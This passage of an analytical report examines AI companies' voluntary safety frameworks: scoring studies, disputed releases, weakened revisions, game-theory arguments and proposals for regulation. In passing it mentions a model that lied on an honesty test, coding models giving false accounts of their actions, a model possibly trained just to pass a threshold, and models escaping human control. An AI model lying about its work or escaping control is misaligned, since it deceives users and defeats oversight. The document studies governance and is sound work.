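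Some of the scorers also campaign for stricter rules, so they may interpret unclear evidence against the companies. This probably affects the harshness of the grades more than the ranking, since Wang and colleagues, who worked at universities, put the companies in a similar order. The studies are also not fully independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, though its own reviewers gave the grades. All of the studies rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, which favours large companies with staff to write it.

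### Three disputed releases

None of these studies systematically checks whether companies follow their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute comes closest, but it relies partly on the companies' own answers. Anthropic, for example, reported that it had fully implemented most of the measures in its policy. The best outside evidence comes from disputes over particular releases. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several that the Midas Project has investigated. The Midas Project is a party to these disputes, and the companies' replies below come from Gallagher's account.

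OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model to be classified as having "High" cyber capability, one level below "Critical". Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on a later page it conceded that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

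OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods on its own. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading would make the safeguard very weak, because it would depend on a condition that OpenAI could not reliably test. The company says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, and its framework lists this ability as a subject for further work. OpenAI also wrote the text, and courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A safety framework is not a contract, but the same principle seems fair here, because otherwise a company would benefit from its own unclear drafting. The critics have the better argument, but no independent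 body was responsible for settling the question before the release. California's SB 53 was already in force, so the state's attorney general could in principle have asked a court to decide it afterwards.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its model Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

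The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before launching Deep Think. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start.

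A rise in score from 31% to 85% seems clearly to be a material increase. But the passage Gallagher quotes is about evaluating a model, not publishing the results. If Google's second reply is accurate, the company may have kept its promise, though nobody outside could confirm it. The stronger criticism is of Google's first reply, which was misleading if Gallagher's inference is right.

In its August 2025 framework, xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

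This looks like a breach unless the framework contains an exception for coding models, and Gallagher does not mention one. The excuse is also weak, because a coding model often acts on a computer with little supervision, so a false account of what it has done can cause real damage. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. That may be a coincidence, or xAI may have trained the model until it passed.

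The xAI case is the easiest to judge because the limit was a number, while the companies in the other two cases could argue about what their own words meant. Vague wording therefore protects a company from accusations as well as fines, even though Stelling and colleagues would give it a lower score. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI also released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

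Three disputes cannot show how often companies break their frameworks. The Midas Project looks for breaches, and nobody publicizes a test that took place on time. Some breaches, such as a skipped internal review, also leave no public trace. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 is public only because the company reported it.

### Commitments kept at a cost

A promise is a better guide to a company's behaviour once the company has given something up to keep it. The clearest example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which demanded unrestricted use of the company's model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

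Anthropic could have kept the contract by agreeing to the customer's demands, so its refusal is stronger evidence of sincerity than a high score for publishing documents. The refusal is weaker evidence that the company would follow its safety framework, because pausing the training of a new model could make a company fall behind the leading developers, a bigger loss than one contract. The refusal may also have improved Anthropic's standing with its staff and other customers.

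A company can also keep to a limit that is not a good one. When an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive about the company's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded he did not know how the military had used the model, but maintained that such use would not cross the company's red lines because a person had made the final decision. Reviewers for the index praised Anthropic's limits on surveillance and criticised its "questionable military engagements".

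OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work with Astra in August 2026 is more closely connected to a safety framework. The delay was a sacrifice, and OpenAI made it before it had proof that the model had reached the Critical threshold. But the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, so OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful whatever its framework required.

### Whether the commitments changed what companies did

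OpenAI might have paused that work even without a framework, and Anthropic might have refused the Pentagon even if it had never published any limits. The scoring studies likewise can show that a company's conduct matches a promise, but not that the promise caused it.

Wang and colleagues credit companies for some conduct that came before their commitments. Meta received two points for a climate project and a training scheme that it had announced in 2022, and Salesforce received one for joining a task force on child protection in 2019. The first companies to sign may also have scored higher partly because, as Wang and colleagues suspect, their ordinary business practices already matched the commitments better.

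A better test would score each company on evidence from before and after it signed, and compare the change with the change at similar companies that did not sign. King and Lenox did something like this for chemical plants. The test would be harder to run for AI because there are only a few frontier developers and most have signed a commitment. New laws and more capable models could also have changed companies' behaviour over the same period.

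Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, seven signed the Seoul pledge, and five of those have published frameworks. The two that did not sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published none. This difference may not be due to the pledge, because both are Chinese companies subject to different rules, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that did sign, has not published a framework either. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge was not the reason they wrote them.

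The Seoul pledge may well have influenced companies that had no framework at the time, such as Meta, Amazon and xAI. Each published one in the year of the deadline, although European and Californian rules were also approaching. The pledge specified a document and a date, so outsiders could check compliance more easily than they could with a promise to "empower" a team.

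## Why voluntary commitments are weakened, and what is proposed

A company can rewrite its safety framework, so it can follow the current version and still do less than it once promised. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all revised theirs. Some revisions made the rules stricter, while others gave the company more freedom, often to account for what competitors might do.

### Old and new wording

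Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do regardless of circumstances from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing model weights became a recommendation, as did a full argument that the risks of automated AI research are under control. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

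The old promise was also weaker than it looked. GovAI points out that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic has therefore moved from strong future safeguards that it could lower if others had none to weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

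The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not mention competitors' models. Version 2 lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. If the other developer has almost no safeguards, almost any safeguards would satisfy the requirement to be more protective. OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models when they judge whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, and the framework attaches none of these conditions to that judgement.

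In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its safety framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but in the April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it still reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk of misuse if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the same version raises the recommended security against misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced groups. But Google DeepMind can accept a lower level of security if it matches what others apply to similar models, so the higher standard may make little difference.

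Meta has softened the headings of its two upper risk levels but kept a similar rule beneath them. The headings were "Stop development" and "Do not release" in Meta (2025), and are "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" in version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta still may not continue developing a critical model until safeguards have reduced the risk.

Meta also made it easier for a model to count as critical. Before, the model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so if two companies' models could each help with the same attack, neither would have qualified. Now a model qualifies if continued development could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. Meta also stopped counting general-purpose AI among the existing tools it compares a model with. But the old text limited access to a critical model to a small number of experts, while the new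 one specifies only "heightened access controls". On balance, the new version seems stricter, despite its softer headings.

### Telling a correction from a retreat

Companies should revise their frameworks when they learn something, so a revision is not evidence of bad faith. Two questions help distinguish a correction from a lowered requirement. Does the new text allow anything the old text would have prevented? If so, has the company given new evidence about the risk or the safeguard that would justify the change even if the company had no competitors?

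| Change | Does the new text allow more? | Is there new evidence that would matter without competitors? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lengthens its testing interval from three months to six (2024) | Yes | Yes, rushed tests were worse | Correction |
| Anthropic stops raising safeguards automatically when a model shows some ability to copy itself and survive on its own (2024) | Yes | Partly, Anthropic had come to think that this level of ability did not require them | Probably a correction |
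| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion under its framework (2025) | Yes | No, persuasion did not fit OpenAI's new criteria for severe harm | Lowered requirement |
| Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause (2026) | Yes | No, the main reason was competitors | Lowered requirement |
| Google DeepMind raises its recommended security (2026) | No | Not needed | Stricter requirement |

Lowering a requirement may still be the right decision. OpenAI, for example, continues to ban political manipulation under its other policies, and Anthropic had a serious argument for its change. But a company that does this should admit that it has lowered the requirement.

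The test is not foolproof, because a company that wants to relax a rule can usually find some evidence for doing so. New evidence is more convincing if the company published it well before one of its models came close to the old limit. Anthropic has adopted a related principle for its public list of safety goals, saying it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it.

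### Why both companies may drop a safeguard they want to keep

Anthropic blames a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose companies A and B each earn 10 from a model every quarter. A safeguard costs a company 4, mostly through delay. If either company drops it, each company loses an expected 3, because an accident would bring lawsuits and lost customers for the whole industry.

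| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 7 |
| **A drops the safeguard** | A gets 7, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it drops the safeguard, because it saves 4 and suffers only 3 in extra damage. B is in the same position. Both therefore drop the safeguard and get 4, although each would get 6 if both kept it. The table leaves out any harm to the public.

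A penalty can change this if its expected cost is more than 1. A fine of 5 with a 10% chance of detection has an expected cost of 0.5, so the companies still gain by dropping the safeguard. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 30%, the expected cost is 1.5 and both companies do better by keeping it. A regulator can therefore make up for small fines with better inspections, up to a point.

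Verification can deter cheating even without fines if each company promises to keep its safeguard only while the other does. Suppose companies A and B compete for eight quarters, and A secretly drops its safeguard at the start. A gains 1 per quarter until B notices and drops its own, after which A loses 2 per quarter. If B notices after one quarter, A gains 1 and then loses 14. If B takes six quarters to notice, A gains 6 and loses only 4, so it still comes out ahead by 2. Continuous checks by outside evaluators would therefore make such promises much safer to rely on than occasional audits would.

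The result depends on how much of the damage falls on the company that causes it. If dropping the safeguard did 5 in damage to A, A would keep it whatever B did. This may help explain which promises last. A company has its own reasons to stop its chatbot from helping a terrorist, since investigators could trace the attack back to the company. It has less reason to pay alone for very expensive protection against a danger that several companies create together. Anthropic's revision fits this pattern, because it kept the existing safeguards against biological weapons and made more expensive future safeguards conditional.

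### How small increases in risk add up

Marginal-risk reasoning, in which a company asks how much its own model adds to the danger from existing ones, can make the problem worse. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks explicitly or implicitly referred to competitors' models in this way. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but warn that using competitors as the baseline can erode standards. One careless company might set off a rapid decline as others follow, or standards might slip in many small steps without anyone noticing.

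Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and each of six companies considers it acceptable to raise that risk by a tenth of its current level. The first company relaxes its safeguards and the risk rises to 1.1%. Each of the others then does the same, measuring its increase from the level the previous company left. After all six have done this once, the risk is about 1.8%. After a second round it is 3.1%, about triple the original risk, although no single step raised it by more than a tenth. A fixed baseline would prevent this. If the companies agreed that the total must not exceed 1.1%, the first would use up the whole allowance and the others could not relax their safeguards.

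The comparison is also hard to make accurately. A company has to show that a competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Companies sometimes cannot tell whether even their own models have passed a threshold.

Even an accurate comparison may not justify lower safeguards. Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers already know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, so a second model that gives bad advice adds to the harm from the first. The risk of losing control also adds up. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes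 is nearly 2%, and the models might also make each other more dangerous.

Other industries rarely accept this kind of argument. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people. They also describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines and developed a disease that exposure at any two of them would have caused. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five operators liable.

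### The defence and the criticism

Anthropic's defence is mainly that a pause intended to reduce risk could increase it. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier or influence how the industry behaves. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, also thinks the very highest security standards are not yet possible, in which case promising to meet them would have meant stopping.

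Supporters can also point to harm from rigid early promises. Anthropic's three-month deadline took staff away from better tests, and the company found that specifying safeguards for much more capable models in advance was "overly rigid". GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were initially critical of the new policy but came to support it on balance. They thought that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have either fallen behind or relied on the exception, and relying on the exception would have encouraged it to understate the risk its models added. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks.

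The strongest reply is that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. If the company can withdraw the promise as that point approaches, the promise never restrains it, yet the company has the public's trust in the meantime. Some people complained that Anthropic had let them believe the commitment was binding, and GovAI agrees that Anthropic failed to correct this impression. Anthropic also acted early, since it wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, had "not yet arisen".

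GovAI raises further objections despite its overall support. It argues that a pause by a leading company would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to solve the collective action problem. A report in which the company finds an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead would have much less effect. Other companies may also copy the weaker promises without copying the new Risk Reports. The Future of Life Institute's graders were similarly critical.

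OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence that voluntary promises can bind. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. This was the first time it had paused any development over safety. Its framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from its new security work. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, though the break-in had made them more urgent.

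OpenAI was still among the leading developers in December, so a company can pause alone for two weeks without losing its place, but this is little evidence about a year-long pause. Anthropic's argument therefore seems convincing against an open-ended promise to stop alone, but not against every demanding promise. Anthropic could have committed to a fixed-length pause, or to the less demanding measures that GovAI suggests, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

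### What each remedy would fix

Both sides of this argument accept that one company cannot solve the problem alone. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for companies to act together and for governments to change companies' incentives and make monitoring easier.

**Competitor-contingent commitments** need no new law. Under version 3.0 of its policy, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay its model until it can match or exceed their safeguards. If only one competitor develops a much better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant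 effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises remove the fear of being the only one to stop. But neither promise to delay covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic would also need good evidence about its competitors' models and safeguards, which it rarely has. Independent evaluators working at all the leading companies could provide some of that evidence.

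Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed **an industry standards body** on 14 July 2026. It would be modelled on FINRA, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Developers would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would develop common tests, which would later become mandatory, as The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* explains. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

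The power to coordinate a slowdown is the most valuable part of the scheme, because it could move all the companies to the better outcome at once. Common tests would also help them compare one another's models. But while the scheme is voluntary, a company can withhold a worrying model from it. A check before release would also miss models that are only used inside the company, as in the Hugging Face case. The Joint Commitment of September gives nobody the power to order a slowdown.

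Amodei wants **a law that lets the government stop a model**. In July he favoured a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

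This plan addresses the incentive to drop safeguards most directly, because no American company would gain an advantage by refusing to take part. It also covers models before release and partly answers GovAI's criticism that Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Its main weakness is that Congress has to pass it. It also would not bind developers abroad. Closed models lead open-weight ones by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, and a wait of two or three months would use up much of that lead if it delayed the next American model by the same amount.

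Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) mainly calls for **mandatory government testing** of the most advanced models before release. Companies would still test their own models, and qualified outsiders would check them. Microsoft also wants stronger limits on AI research as that research becomes more autonomous, and it wants legislators to decide in advance when a government may impose further measures, such as restricting a company's access to computing power. Providers of computing power would have to check who their largest customers are, which could help governments find developers that avoid the rules. Whether the testing reduces risk will depend on what happens to models that fail.

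| Proposal | Makes it costly to drop safeguards | Gives outsiders evidence | Covers unwilling companies | Covers models before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments | No | No, they depend on evidence from elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Hassabis's standards body | Only once mandatory | Yes, through common tests | Only once mandatory | For about 30 days before release |
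| Amodei's legislative plan | Yes | Yes, through evaluators inside companies | Yes, within the United States | Yes |
| Microsoft's mandatory testing | Yes, if failing a test blocks release | Yes, mainly to governments | Yes, in countries that adopt it | Yes, through tests and limits on autonomous research |

### Whether the rules would favour large companies

Google, Anthropic and Microsoft would have to follow the rules they propose, but could also benefit from them. Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that companies would use regulation to serve their own interests.

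The objection has a sound economic basis, because many compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. If tests, lawyers and security staff cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Established companies also have more influence over the standards, and may choose tests that suit their own methods. If smaller companies were driven out, customers would have fewer suppliers, and a handful of companies would have more control over a powerful technology.

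The proposals partly address this by focusing on the most capable models. Axios notes that none of the AI leaders it compared wants a broad crackdown, and Anthropic says in its policy that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Such exemptions protect start-ups that build on existing models more than those trying to catch up with the leaders, which would face the full cost just as they became serious competitors. Governments could reduce that cost by providing the tests themselves and charging fees in proportion to revenue.

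The objection is most serious for the body Hassabis proposes, since the industry would pay for it. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support for the idea was growing, but questioned whether it was a good one. Microsoft proposes that governments build on existing industry practice but keep control of the requirements and the important decisions. This would give companies less opportunity to write rules for their own benefit, provided governments have enough experts of their own to disagree with them.
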